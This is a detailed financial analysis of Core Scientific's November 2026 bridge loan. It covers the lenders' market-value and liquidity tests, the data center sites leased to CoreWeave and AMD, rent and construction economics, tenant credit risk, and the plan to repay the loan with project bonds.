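The test may get easier to pass in January, when the Tranche 1 warrants expire. If holders exercise all of them, the number of issued shares would rise to about 419 million, and the lowest share price that meets the $3 billion threshold on that count would fall from $9.31 to about $7.16. The company would receive some new cash, but existing owners would be no richer.

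### Why lenders watch the share price

A share price is a crude measure of a company's health, but it reflects news faster than Core Scientific's accounts, which come out once a quarter and cover a period that has already ended. If a tenant cancels a contract, the shares will probably fall that day, and the lenders can refuse to lend more the next day.

The market value also helps lenders judge whether the company could repay them by selling shares. Suppose the bond sale failed and Core Scientific had to raise the full $1.125 billion from shareholders. At a value of $3 billion, it would have to increase its share count by about 38%, which is painful but possible. At $1 billion, it would have to more than double it and might not find enough buyers.

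But the test can cut off credit just when the company needs it. Suppose construction falls behind schedule in February, investors sell, and the shares drop to $8. Because of the delay, bond buyers also want a higher interest rate, so the company postpones its bond sale. It now needs cash to keep building, but its issued shares are worth only $2.58 billion. The treasury stock method gives a value of about $2.76 billion, which is still too low, so the lenders can refuse to provide the $200 million. Contractors would then have more reason to worry about being paid, and the shares could fall again.

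The test is meant to keep the lenders from having to put more money into a borrower whose prospects are getting worse. They agreed to lend another $200 million to a company worth at least $3 billion. The lenders already have $925 million at stake, so they might still waive the test if a little more cash would save a half-finished building. But that would be their choice, and they would probably charge a fee or a higher rate.

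The test applies when the company borrows, so a low share price doesn't by itself force Core Scientific to repay the $925 million it has already borrowed.

Core Scientific can also protect itself by drawing the $200 million as soon as the block lifts, even if it doesn't need the cash yet. This would cost about $43,000 a day in interest, minus any interest the company earned by keeping the money in the bank.

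Bad news about the grid could make the company fail both conditions together. On September 16, investors learned that ERCOT had conditionally approved 3.2 gigawatts of Texas capacity for Cipher Digital, a rival of Core Scientific. Core Scientific's shares rose 4%, according to Moadel (2026) in *Cipher Digital Surges 9% on Conditional ERCOT Status for 3.2 GW*. One day's trading is thin evidence, since shares move for many reasons, but if good news about another company's power can raise the price, bad news about Pecos could lower it. If an investor thinks each condition has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting both is probably somewhat higher than the 81% given by multiplying, because the conditions are likely to be met together or to fail together. Failing both would also do more damage, because the company would lose power, share value and credit at the same time.

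### Cash and the August credit package

The liquidity requirement protects lenders from a simpler risk, that the borrower runs out of money before the bond proceeds arrive. Core Scientific must have $150 million in liquidity each time it borrows. That would cover about five months of interest on its main debts, but less than two months of construction at the rate implied by the contracts it had signed by March. With most of the $925 million presumably still unspent in early December, the company should meet the requirement easily for now, but its margin will shrink as it pays its contractors.

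The company accepted very similar tests in its August 2026 credit package, for which JPMorgan Chase is the agent. Besides the $500 million for letters of credit, the package includes a $100 million revolving credit line, which the company can borrow from, repay and borrow from again. It lasts three years, or four if the company chooses. Core Scientific says it had used none of the line on the day it signed.

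| | August credit package | November loan |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of at least $3 billion | Each time the company borrows from the revolving line | Each time the company borrows |
| Liquidity of at least $150 million | At the end of every quarter | Each time the company borrows |

The August liquidity test is stricter because it applies whether or not the company borrows. The company must pass it on December 31 and again on March 31, and failing would breach the agreement.

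For the August test, liquidity means unrestricted cash plus whatever the company can still borrow from the revolving line. With the full $100 million available, it needs only $50 million of cash to pass. But it can't use the line if its market value is below $3 billion, and the lenders could then argue that the $100 million is no longer "available" and shouldn't count. A fall in the share price could therefore block $300 million of credit across the two agreements and raise the cash the company needs for the August test from $50 million to $150 million.

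The letters of credit, by contrast, could raise the company's measured liquidity. Core Scientific expected them to free roughly $300 million of cash, which alone is twice the $150 million minimum. With the unused revolving line included, the increase could be as much as $400 million. The company would be no richer, though, and would owe the bank if a utility ever claimed on a letter.

The $3 billion test doesn't apply to the letters of credit, so Core Scientific can keep replacing cash deposits with letters even if its share price falls, up to the $500 million limit. In that case, the letters are a more dependable source of cash than the revolving line or the last $200 million of the November loan. They also help with Batch Zero, where some projects must post financial security and ERCOT accepts a letter of credit as evidence of it. Core Scientific had already posted the collateral for Pecos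 by September.

### The cap on spending at Pecos

If Core Scientific borrowed the remaining $200 million, the cap on Pecos spending would rise by $100 million, to $562.5 million. The cap limits the lenders' losses if the site fails.

The amount of new money that could go to Pecos depends on how much of the loan the company has already spent there. If it has spent $300 million in the county, it could use all $200 million there and stay under the cap. If it has reached the current ceiling, it could use only half there, and the other $100 million would have to go to sites such as Muskogee or Hunt County.

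## What the money builds and who will pay rent

Core Scientific has leased out about 1.1 gigawatts of data center capacity. CoreWeave has a little over half of it, and most of that share is open. AMD, a large American chipmaker, agreed in July 2026 to lease the rest, none of which has opened yet. The contracts should bring in more than $24 billion over their full terms, according to Core Scientific's second-quarter results for 2026.

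### The sites

The construction schedule below comes from StatementDog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call with analysts. Quartz (2026) reports how the AMD megawatts are divided.

| Site | Leased megawatts | Tenant | Stage | Expected first rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Denton, Texas; Marble, North Carolina; Muskogee, Oklahoma (first building) | About 440 in total | CoreWeave | Open | Already paying |
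| Dalton, Georgia (Phase 2) | About 150 | CoreWeave | Partly open, with completion due in early 2027 | Already paying for about 45 megawatts |
| Pecos, Texas | Part of AMD's 377 | AMD | Building up, equipment arriving | First half of 2027 |
| Hunt County, Texas | Part of AMD's 377 | AMD | Early work | 2027 or 2028 |
| Muskogee (second building) | Part of AMD's 377 | AMD | Early work | 2027 or 2028 |
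| Auburn, Alabama | 152 together with Dalton Phase 3 | Unnamed cloud company, with AMD's backing | Early work | 2027 or 2028 |
| Dalton (Phase 3) | See Auburn | Unnamed cloud company, with AMD's backing | Early work | 2027 or 2028 |

The 45 megawatts at Dalton are an estimate. In July CoreWeave was already paying rent on 437 megawatts, known as billing capacity, which was nearly all the capacity at Core Scientific's four other campuses. By November billing capacity had reached 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). The increase must have come almost entirely from Dalton, where the company had expected to start deliveries only at the end of the year. About 105 megawatts of CoreWeave's capacity were still to be billed.

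Pecos is the most advanced of the AMD sites. In July the company was finishing the shell of a building there for the first 185 megawatts. On the July call, Sullivan described the building as complete, while the chief financial officer, Jim Nygaard, said it was a few weeks away. If AMD leases all 185 megawatts, Hunt County and Muskogee would share the other 192.

Rent can start well after a building gets power, because the company has to test the systems and the tenant has to accept the hall. Core Scientific had supplied power to about 350 megawatts by early March 2026, according to its fourth-quarter 2025 results, but it was billing for only 243 at the end of that month, which left more than 100 megawatts with power but no rent. A similar lag at Pecos could delay the first rent from AMD until the second half of 2027.

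Core Scientific expects to deliver about half of the AMD capacity in 2027 and half in 2028. When the bridge loan comes due in November 2027, at least half of that capacity will probably still be under construction.

### Which projects the loan pays for

CFi.CN reported that all the sites under development had 12-year contracts with CoreWeave, worth about $10 billion. That fairly described the company's leases before July 2026, but it leaves out AMD, the other tenant. Core Scientific says the loan is for "customer-contracted projects", which could mean projects for either company.

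Most of the money is probably going to the AMD sites. CoreWeave has only about 105 megawatts left to open, and it pays for much of its own construction. The lenders also limited spending at Pecos, where CoreWeave has no lease, to half of the loan, which suggests that Pecos was likely to take a large share.

Core Scientific's plan to repay the bridge loan with new project bonds also fits AMD's data centers much better than CoreWeave's. The company has already sold project bonds against the CoreWeave contracts, and Nygaard said in July that it would use the same structure to finance the AMD sites.

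Some of the money could still go to projects without a tenant, since the loan's permitted uses are broad. In July the company was prepared to spend up to about $1 billion on early work for roughly 500 megawatts of future capacity before any customer had signed for it. Sullivan credits this approach with winning the AMD deal, because AMD could inspect sites where work had already begun. But the company could also spend heavily on a site and then fail to find a tenant.

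### What construction costs

Core Scientific expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on the AMD sites, or about $6 billion for all 530 megawatts. The estimate covers three kinds of spending:

- labor on the site, including electricians, pipe fitters and supervisors
- equipment such as transformers, generators, chillers and liquid cooling systems
- design, permits, grid connections, insurance, testing and a reserve for surprises

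At $11.5 million per megawatt, the $925 million would pay for about 80 megawatts, or 15% of the AMD program. The loan can keep contractors working and secure equipment that takes a long time to arrive, but it isn't enough to finish the five sites. Even if the company repays the loan on time, it will need several billion dollars more.

By July the company had already committed about $1 billion across these projects, or roughly $2 million per megawatt.

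The estimate is higher than the cost of the CoreWeave sites. Matt Brown, the chief operating officer, said the main reason was labor, since the large electrical and mechanical contractors have about as much work as they can take. Tariffs and equipment shortages have also raised costs, and some of the designs are different. If costs on the AMD sites rose by another 10%, Core Scientific would need $600 million more, nearly two thirds of what it borrowed in November. The rent would stay the same unless the leases let the company pass on the overrun.

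### Buying grid power in Oklahoma

Core Scientific agreed in May 2026 to pay up to $461 million for Polaris and its 440 megawatts of grid power in Muskogee, according to Cooley. It ended up paying about $444 million. Per megawatt, that is less than a tenth of what it costs to build a data center.

Those 440 megawatts are "gross", meaning all the power the site can draw. Tenants lease less than that because cooling and other equipment use some of it. If tenants could lease three quarters of the total, an assumed but plausible share, the company would have paid about $1.35 million per megawatt it could lease out.

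Hunt County was much cheaper, at about $540,000 per gross megawatt. The power there comes in stages, on a schedule ERCOT has approved, whereas Nordqvist describes the Muskogee capacity as already connected to the grid. Part of Muskogee's higher price may be for getting power sooner. Muskogee is also outside ERCOT's territory, so the Texas audit can't delay it.

Speed is valuable because other new sites will take years. The company has identified more than 2 gigawatts of possible power for future projects, but it doesn't expect the first of it until between late 2028 and 2030. Each megawatt leased to AMD would probably bring in about $1.5 million in its first year, more than the company paid per megawatt of power in Muskogee.

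If the Pecos estimate above is right, at most 192 megawatts are left for Muskogee and Hunt County together, so the AMD lease in Muskogee can't use all of the Polaris power. Much of the purchase is therefore a bet on further leases. The November loan didn't pay for Polaris directly, but the company would have needed to borrow less if it had kept the $444 million.

### The CoreWeave contracts

CoreWeave began with 16 megawatts in Austin in 2024 and has since expanded to 590 megawatts at five campuses. The contracts run for 12 years, and Core Scientific expects more than $10 billion from them.

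Some reports of the November loan instead give $3.5 billion, which covers only the first agreements, from 2024. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists that figure under the company's 2024 investor day, which took place before CoreWeave added most of its capacity. Using it with today's 590 megawatts gives a rent about a third of the real one.

CoreWeave also pays for a large part of the construction. When it added its last 70 megawatts in February 2025, Core Scientific agreed to contribute $104 million, or $1.5 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave took on the rest, according to Core Scientific's announcement. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave funded $129.9 million of Core Scientific's $389.2 million in capital spending, according to Core Scientific's quarterly results. The February 2025 contract also allows two five-year renewals.

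These terms are unusually good for a landlord. Rent from the 70 megawatts should cover the $104 million in about a year, before running costs. Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, put the average return on assets from the CoreWeave contracts at 75% over five years, according to The Block's *Core Scientific ties its AI pivot to AMD in multi-gigawatt infrastructure deal*. They warned that most bitcoin miners who try the same switch can't expect returns close to that.

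### The AMD agreements

The AMD agreements cover about 530 megawatts at five sites for 15 years. They should bring in more than $14 billion in base revenue, and the rent rises by 2.5% a year.

AMD leases 377 megawatts (the company rounds this to 380) at Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee. These are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. The unnamed cloud company leases the 152 megawatts at Auburn and Dalton under modified gross leases, under which the landlord pays some of those costs out of the rent.

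Suppose a hall costs $1 million a year in taxes, insurance and maintenance. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant might pay $10 million in rent and cover the $1 million itself. Under a modified gross lease, it might pay $11 million and leave all the costs to the landlord. The landlord keeps $10 million either way. If the costs then rise to $1.5 million, the landlord still keeps $10 million under the triple-net lease, but only $9.5 million under the modified gross lease until the rent goes up.

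At Auburn and Dalton, Core Scientific therefore takes on more risk from rising costs. It also has a tenant whose finances outsiders can't check, although AMD has promised to support the tenant's credit for the full 15 years. That promise makes the two groups of leases similar for bond investors, who can rely on AMD in both cases if the rent stops. AMD has no right to take over Core Scientific's ownership stake in the projects, though backers in some similar deals have received that right.

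In return, AMD got an exclusive right to reserve up to 2 gigawatts more at Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee. The right applies only at certain times and under certain conditions, and Core Scientific won't offer the reserved capacity to other customers in the meantime. Sullivan said any new leases would have "substantially similar terms" to the existing ones. That could become expensive for Core Scientific, because construction costs have been rising every year. If a megawatt cost $14 million to build in 2029, the company might have to rent it out on terms it agreed to when the cost was $11 million or $12 million.

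AMD also received warrants for 30 million shares, of which 6.5 million vested when the parties signed the leases, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Lands $14 Billion AMD AI Data Center Deal*. Core Scientific's older warrants and convertible notes could create another 174 million shares. AMD gains only if the shares rise above the exercise price, which is close to the market price in July. If all the warrants had vested, a share price $10 above the exercise price would be worth $300 million to AMD. That would be like a 2% discount on the rent at the existing shareholders' expense.

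### Rent per megawatt

Dividing each contract's value by its megawatts and years gives an average rent.

| | CoreWeave | AMD agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | More than $10 billion | More than $14 billion |
| Leased capacity | 590 megawatts | 530 megawatts |
| Term | 12 years | 15 years |
| Average rent per megawatt-year | About $1.41 million | About $1.76 million |
| Core Scientific's construction cost per megawatt | $1.5 million on the last 70 megawatts | $11 million to $12 million |

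The CoreWeave figure fits Core Scientific's recent accounts. In July the company put the average yearly revenue from its 437 billing megawatts at about $635 million, or $1.45 million per megawatt.

AMD seems to pay about 21% more than that, or roughly $310,000 more per megawatt each year. But Core Scientific spends about $10 million more per megawatt to get it, so the extra rent is only about 3% a year on the extra spending. If the terms for CoreWeave's last 70 megawatts are typical, the AMD deal is much less profitable for each dollar Core Scientific invests. That doesn't make it a bad deal, because few tenants would now offer to pay for most of their own building.

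The comparison also depends on whether the $14 billion includes the annual rent increases. If it does, AMD's rent starts at about $1.47 million per megawatt, almost the same as CoreWeave's average, and reaches $2.08 million in the fifteenth year. If it doesn't, AMD's rent starts at $1.76 million per megawatt and totals about $16.7 billion. The first reading seems more likely, since companies usually include fixed increases when they announce a lease's value.

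CoreWeave's rent also rises over time, but Core Scientific spreads it evenly over the 12 years in its accounts, so it reports more revenue in the early years than it collects in cash. A lender judging whether the company can pay interest in 2027 should look at the cash it collects rather than the revenue it reports.

The rents also differ by type of lease. The landlord pays almost no property costs out of most of AMD's rent, but has to cover some out of the rent from Auburn and Dalton. The $1.76 million is an average across both kinds of rent.

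CoreWeave's rent can't be calculated from quarterly revenue. Core Scientific reported $215.4 million of colocation revenue for the third quarter, or about $1.78 million a year for each of the 485 megawatts. That happens to match AMD's average, but at $1.45 million per megawatt a year, the rent would have been no more than about $176 million for the quarter. The rest is probably electricity and other costs that the company passes on to CoreWeave.

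### Can CoreWeave pay?

All of this assumes that the tenants last as long as their leases. CoreWeave is the more worrying of the two. It borrows to buy AI chips, and by late 2026 it had almost $47 billion of debt. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), it had about $14 billion of debt and another $34 billion of lease payments still to come. The two debt figures may not cover the same borrowing, but the increase is too large for that to matter much.

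In October 2026 CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels. Investors usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than US government debt, because buyers then see a serious risk of default. Low bond prices make new borrowing expensive for CoreWeave, though they don't reduce the cash it already has. The company needs to borrow often because it is still buying chips and has old loans to refinance.

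CoreWeave's debt is a bigger burden than its rent to Core Scientific. CoreWeave would owe about $857 million a year in rent on all 590 megawatts, at $1.45 million per megawatt. If it paid an average of 9% on its debt (a rate chosen only for illustration), its annual interest would be about $4.2 billion, nearly five times the rent.

CoreWeave's main defense is its backlog, the revenue that customers have agreed to pay for services it has yet to provide. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also beat expectations for the third quarter and raised its forecast for the year, which stopped a slide in its shares. The backlog and these results are decent evidence that customers want what CoreWeave sells, but weaker evidence that it can repay its debt, because backlog is revenue before costs, and CoreWeave has to buy chips and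 open data halls before it can collect that revenue.

The backlog also depends on landlords finishing data centers on time. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for that year because an outside developer was behind schedule. The customer agreed to a later delivery date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract but had to wait for the money.

A bigger concern for Core Scientific is how long CoreWeave's own customers have committed to stay. In August 2026 CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Those contracts may not be typical of CoreWeave's others. But if many of its customers have signed for three years, CoreWeave will have to find new business several times during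 a 12-year lease as its chips age.

If CoreWeave went bankrupt, Core Scientific might do better than CoreWeave's bondholders. American law lets a bankrupt tenant choose which leases to keep, but the tenant must go on paying rent on those it keeps. CoreWeave's chips earn nothing without power and cooling, so it would have good reason to keep the lease on any hall full of chips that customers were paying to use.

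It could also threaten to leave unless Core Scientific lowered the rent. A 20% cut would cost Core Scientific about $171 million a year. If CoreWeave did leave, the law would limit how much future rent a landlord could claim. For a property lease the limit is one year's rent or, if greater, the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. With ten years left on every lease, Core Scientific could claim roughly $1.3 billion of the $8.6 billion it was still owed, and might collect only part of that. (A court would first have to treat the colocation contracts as property leases.)

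Core Scientific would then look for another tenant. Sullivan says data center space is in very short supply, and the AMD deal supports this claim. But CoreWeave would most likely fail when demand for AI computing was weak, and by then the shortage might be over.

### Can AMD pay?

AMD is a much safer tenant. Its rent and the rent it backs would average about $930 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $34.6 billion. Sullivan calls AMD an investment-grade company, meaning its debt has a low risk of default, and says this made him confident that the projects could attract bond investors even as interest rates rose. He has an interest in saying so, but AMD would have to shrink enormously before this rent became hard to pay.

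AMD depends on the same AI boom as CoreWeave. It is renting the space so that customers can use its chips. If those customers disappeared, AMD could be left with empty halls, and its chip sales would probably fall at the same time. But it would still owe the rent, so the loss would fall on AMD before it reached Core Scientific.

AMD's good credit will help bond investors more than it helps Core Scientific in the next few months. In its July quarterly filing, Core Scientific still attributed all its colocation revenue to a single customer, according to Sandmark's *Core Scientific's $14bn AMD Deal Vindicates Its Rejection of CoreWeave*. That customer is CoreWeave, and AMD won't start paying until Core Scientific delivers the first halls at Pecos. If CoreWeave missed a payment in early 2027, Core Scientific would lose its main source of cash while trying to sell bonds on the strength of AMD's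 credit.

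## Repaying the loan with project bonds

Core Scientific plans to repay the November loan the way it repaid the March one, by moving data centers into a separate company that borrows against their rent. It published a detailed description of this arrangement in April 2026, when it began selling the $3.3 billion of bonds that repaid the March loan.

### How a project bond works

1. The parent company sets up a new company, the issuer, that does nothing except own the projects. For the April bonds this was Core Scientific Finance I LLC, which has a subsidiary for each of the five CoreWeave campuses.
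2. The parent moves what the projects need into those companies, including land, leases, the tenant's contracts and the right to use the power.
3. The new companies pledge nearly all of it to the bondholders. The holding company above them also pledges its ownership of the issuer, so that after a default the bondholders could take over the whole business at once.
4. The issuer sells the bonds to large institutions, puts some of the money into a reserve and passes the rest up to the parent.
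5. The tenant pays its rent into a controlled account called a lockbox. The money goes first to running costs, then to interest and repayments on the bonds, and only then to other uses, such as payments to the parent.

Moving the assets takes time because some contracts can't be transferred without another party's consent. When the April sale began, Core Scientific was still waiting for its Austin landlord to approve a transfer, and it needed several utilities to let the new companies use power that the parent had contracted to buy. It went ahead with the sale and agreed to try to finish any remaining transfers within 60 days of closing.

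The company may have a head start this time because subsidiaries, rather than the parent, took out the bridge loan. Their names, Core Scientific Finance II and Finance III, suggest that they are meant to issue the next bonds. If they already own the new sites, much of the preparation for those bonds is done.

At some sites, bondholders couldn't sell the buildings. Denton, which has 262 of CoreWeave's 590 megawatts, stands on land leased from the city. The city gets the buildings when the lease ends, and the lease ends if the power contract does. Bondholders there have a claim on a lease, a power supply and a tenant, which are worth much more together than apart.

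The parent company, Core Scientific, Inc., doesn't guarantee the April bonds. If CoreWeave stopped paying, the bondholders could take the data centers, but they couldn't make the parent cover the rest of the debt. The bonds' separation from the parent also protects the bondholders, because if the parent went bankrupt, the rent should still go to them first.

The parent gave an uncapped completion guarantee for every campus except Austin, which was already complete, so it must supply whatever the issuer lacks to finish construction. Core Scientific's shareholders therefore bear most of the risk that construction costs too much, and bondholders bear most of the risk that the tenant fails.

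If the new bonds have the same terms, repaying the November loan with them would remove a $925 million debt that the parent guarantees. The parent would instead have to guarantee that the new data centers get finished, which could cost it nothing or a great deal.

### What is left for the parent

The parent's lenders depend on the cash left after the bondholders are paid. Core Scientific gave investors a forecast of this cash for the CoreWeave sites, and the table shows three of the forecast years, in millions of dollars.

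| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including electricity that CoreWeave pays for | 1,346 | 1,396 | 1,420 |
| Running costs, including that electricity | 761 | 779 | 782 |
| Repayments to CoreWeave and some maintenance | 301 | 237 | 33 |
| Interest on the bonds | 261 | 261 | 255 |
| Repayment of the bonds | 0 | 0 | 254 |
| Left for the parent | 23 | 119 | 97 |

The forecast assumed an interest rate of 8.25%. At the actual rate of 7.75%, the issuer saves about $16 million a year, so the parent could expect about $39 million in 2027.

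Little is left in 2027 because CoreWeave will be recovering part of what it spent on construction. It keeps half of each month's rent until it has recovered up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Rent at most of the sites starts at $100 per kilowatt a month, or $1.2 million per megawatt a year, so the discount lasts almost two and a half years. Most of the discount will have ended by 2029, but the issuer then has to start repaying the bonds.

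The parent's own bills are much larger than $39 million. Its cash overhead was just over $30 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, or about $120 million a year. A full year of interest on the November loan and the older convertible notes would add about $85 million. The CoreWeave sites would cover less than a fifth of the total, and the parent would have to find the rest elsewhere.

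A 6% shortfall in CoreWeave's rent would use up even that $39 million, because the full rent on 590 megawatts is roughly $700 million a year before the discount. The issuer has a reserve to keep paying the bondholders during a shortfall, but the parent's lenders have no claim on that money until the bondholders no longer need it.

The banks behind the August credit package have a first-priority lien on substantially all the parent's assets. But the parent doesn't own the CoreWeave sites directly. It owns the company that holds them, which already owes $3.3 billion. If that company sold the sites for $4 billion after a default, about $700 million would be left for the parent and its lenders, while a $3 billion sale would leave them nothing. Lawyers call this structural subordination. Each new project bond extends it to more of the business, because more of the rent goes to bondholders first.

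The leftover cash couldn't repay the November loan either. The forecast shows only $379 million reaching the parent over almost six years, from 2026 to 2031, or perhaps $460 million at the actual interest rate. That is half of what the company borrowed in November.

### The March loan and the April bonds

The March loan began at $500 million, all from Morgan Stanley. Core Scientific amended the agreement on March 18, and JPMorgan Chase provided another $500 million under an "accordion", a clause that lets a borrower enlarge a loan without negotiating a new one (Core Scientific, 2026). That brought the total to $1 billion, at an interest rate of SOFR plus 2.5 percentage points, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Closes $1 Billion Strategic Financing Facility With Morgan Stanley* (2026).

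The bond sale then took only 15 days, partly because the company sold only to large institutions, which let it skip the public registration that a sale to ordinary investors requires. Investors also accepted an interest rate half a percentage point lower than the company had forecast.

Core Scientific received about $2.9 billion of the $3.3 billion, according to MarketBeat's report on the company's May call with analysts. Selling the bonds cost about $60 million. Most of the remaining $340 million or so went into the reserve, which would cover about 16 months of interest.

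Repaying the bridge loan took up to $1 billion more, leaving at least $1.9 billion. In May, Core Scientific expected to spend roughly $2 billion on land, power, equipment and construction during 2026, including the Hunt County and Polaris purchases. At that rate, the remaining bond money would last about a year, which helps explain why the company was borrowing again in November.

Nygaard told analysts that the bonds let most of the proceeds go to "new projects outside the box", meaning projects that don't belong to the issuer. CoreWeave's rent has therefore already helped pay for the early work on the AMD sites. Core Scientific can't easily borrow against that rent again while the April bonds are outstanding, so it now has to raise money for the AMD sites against the rent from those sites.

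### When the loan must be repaid early

Core Scientific can repay the November loan early without a penalty, so it could pay off the banks on the day the new bonds close. Repaying bonds in their first few years often costs extra. It therefore makes sense to use a bridge loan until the bond sale and to issue bonds only when the company wants to keep the debt.

Cape Fear Advisors reported that the company must also use any cash from new shares, new debt, asset sales or tenants' termination fees to repay the loan early. If the company sold $600 million of bonds, the banks would get all the proceeds left after costs and any reserve, and it would still owe them more than $325 million.

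Core Scientific would have to sell about $1.1 billion of bonds to repay the $925 million. This assumes a 10% interest rate, selling costs like those in April, and a reserve of 18 months' interest, a little more than in April because the AMD sites earn no rent yet. Only bonds sold beyond that amount would raise new money for construction.

Agreements like this usually exempt some cash, such as money from employee share plans or from selling old equipment that the company soon replaces. The treatment of the August credit line matters more, because if borrowing from it counted as new debt, the company would have to pay the borrowed money, up to $100 million, to the November lenders instead of spending it on construction.

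The Tranche 1 warrants matter most because they could bring in about $659 million by January 23. If all of that had to go to the lenders, the new bonds would need to repay only about $266 million.

### A more expensive market

Data center developers have relied heavily on high-yield bonds over the past year, according to CFi.CN. These bonds, also called junk bonds, are rated below investment grade and pay more interest because default is more likely. Investors now worry more that companies are overspending on AI, so they ask for higher yields, and developers find it harder to sell new bonds.

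Applied Digital, another company that builds data centers for AI tenants, borrowed at 7% in June 2026. In September CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner moving into the same business, had to make large concessions to investors. By late November Core Scientific's April bonds had fallen to about 93.2 cents on the dollar.

At that price, an investor pays $932 for a bond that pays $77.50 a year, or 8.3% of the price. The investor also gains $68 when the issuer repays the full $1,000 in 2031. Over about four and a half years, that gain adds roughly 1.6 percentage points a year, for a yield of nearly 10%. Core Scientific doesn't pay this yield on the old bonds, but buyers of new bonds can ask for a similar one.

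The new bonds might still cost less than 10%. The April bonds depend on CoreWeave, whose own bonds reached distressed levels in October, while the new ones would depend mainly on AMD.

The price of the November loan gives another clue, since most of that money is probably going to the AMD sites. Its starting margin is one point higher than in March, and short-term rates may have risen by as much as half a point. Adding both to April's 7.75% gives 9.25%. The estimate is crude, because banks lending for a year have different worries from investors buying five-year bonds. But it suggests that Core Scientific's borrowing costs have risen despite AMD's credit.

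The table shows what a $3 billion bond issue would cost and how much it would leave for construction, using the same selling costs and 18-month reserve as above.

| Interest rate | 7.75% | 9.25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest per year | $232.5 million | $277.5 million | $300 million |
| Selling costs | $55 million | $55 million | $55 million |
| Interest set aside for 18 months | $349 million | $416 million | $450 million |
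| Repayment of the November loan | $925 million | $925 million | $925 million |
| Left for construction | $1.67 billion | $1.60 billion | $1.57 billion |

Paying 10% interest instead of 7.75% would cost $67.5 million more each year, about as much as AMD's first-year rent on 46 megawatts. The higher rate would affect the construction budget less, reducing it by about $100 million. In every case the company would have enough new money to build roughly 140 megawatts and would need to raise more to finish all 530.

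### How much AMD's rent can support

The interest rate also affects how much the company can borrow. The first building at Pecos, for example, has 185 megawatts and costs about $2.13 billion at $11.5 million per megawatt. If AMD leases all of it, the building would bring in about $272 million in its first full year, based on the lower of the two estimates of AMD's starting rent, and that amount would rise by 2.5% a year.

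Investors want the rent to exceed the payments on the bonds, so that a small problem doesn't cause a default. Suppose they ask for $1.20 of rent for every dollar due, and the rent has to repay the whole debt over the 15-year lease. Ignoring running costs and interest during construction, the building could support these amounts:

| Interest rate | Debt the rent can repay | Compared with the cost of the building |
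|---|---|---|
| 7.75% | $2.28 billion | $150 million more |
| 9.25% | $2.07 billion | $60 million less |
| 10% | $1.97 billion | $150 million less |

The company could in principle borrow the whole cost of the building if the interest rate is below the break-even rate of about 8.8%. At higher rates, the parent has to put in some of its own money, which it might have to raise by selling shares. The break-even rate is about 9.5% if construction costs $11 million per megawatt, the low end of the company's estimate, and about 8.1% if it costs $12 million.

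At April's rate, project bonds could have covered the full cost of building the AMD sites, but at late November's yields they probably can't, unless construction costs less than expected or the bonds don't have to be fully repaid from the rent.

The April bonds don't have to be paid down in full before they fall due. Core Scientific forecasts that the issuer will still owe about $2.3 billion at the end of 2031, the year the bonds mature, so it will have to borrow again to repay more than two thirds of the original sum. Bonds on similar terms would let the company borrow more against Pecos now, but it would have to refinance both sets of bonds at around the same time.

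### The case for a sale in early 2027

The company's record somewhat supports Sullivan's forecast of early 2027. If the company moved as quickly as it did in the spring, the sale would close on January 25. It could also start the sale much later and still meet his forecast, since the April sale took 15 days from launch to closing.

The exact date of a bond sale may depend on the company's accounts. Underwriters usually want the latest reviewed accounts to be less than 135 days old when a company sells bonds, so a sale based on the third-quarter accounts would have to happen by about February 11. After that, the company would probably wait for its annual results, which came out around the start of March in 2026.

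Core Scientific has also delivered most of the CoreWeave capacity roughly when it said it would. In May it expected to bill for more than 450 megawatts by the end of the summer, and by November it had reached 485. This record matters to bond investors because the AMD projects depend heavily on finishing construction.

AMD's credit is another advantage. Once the Pecos building is full, its first-year rent of about $272 million would cover the annual interest on $2.13 billion even at 10%, or $213 million. Investors may also be more willing to lend in a few months, when the building should be closer to completion and the Texas regulator may have settled the question about its power.

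The deadline also leaves room for a delay. A sale at the end of March would come almost eight months before the loan is due, so the company could wait out a bad month in the bond market. Sullivan had reason to sound confident about the bonds when he announced the bridge loan, but his timetable does allow for some setbacks.

### Reasons for doubt

The spring sale is a less useful precedent than it looks, because the projects behind it were much further along.

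| | April bonds | Planned bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin on the bridge loan before them | 2.50 points | 3.50 points |
| Main tenant | CoreWeave | AMD |
| Capacity paying rent | About 243 megawatts | None yet |
| Construction already paid for | About 80% of $5.5 billion | At most about a third of $6 billion |
| Who pays for most of the construction | CoreWeave | Core Scientific |

The estimate of a third is generous because it adds the $1 billion that the company had committed by July to the entire $925 million from the bridge loan, and assumes that all of this money goes to the AMD sites.

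Until the halls open, bond investors depend on Core Scientific to build them, so AMD's good credit doesn't solve this problem. Bondholders could also lose the tenant they were counting on if a hall is very late and AMD has a cancellation right like CoreWeave's. CoreWeave can cancel an order if a site opens more than 120 days after its target date, not counting delays that CoreWeave causes or Core Scientific can't control.

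A completion guarantee would help, but it would be a much bigger commitment than in April, when about $1.1 billion of work remained and CoreWeave was responsible for most of the cost. The AMD sites still need around $4 billion, and the parent that would give the guarantee has a stock market value of about $3.66 billion.

Core Scientific's use of another bridge loan is only weak evidence that it couldn't sell bonds in November, because it also took one in March, seven weeks before it sold bonds. The higher margin is stronger evidence, since Morgan Stanley knew the company well by November and still charged a percentage point more.

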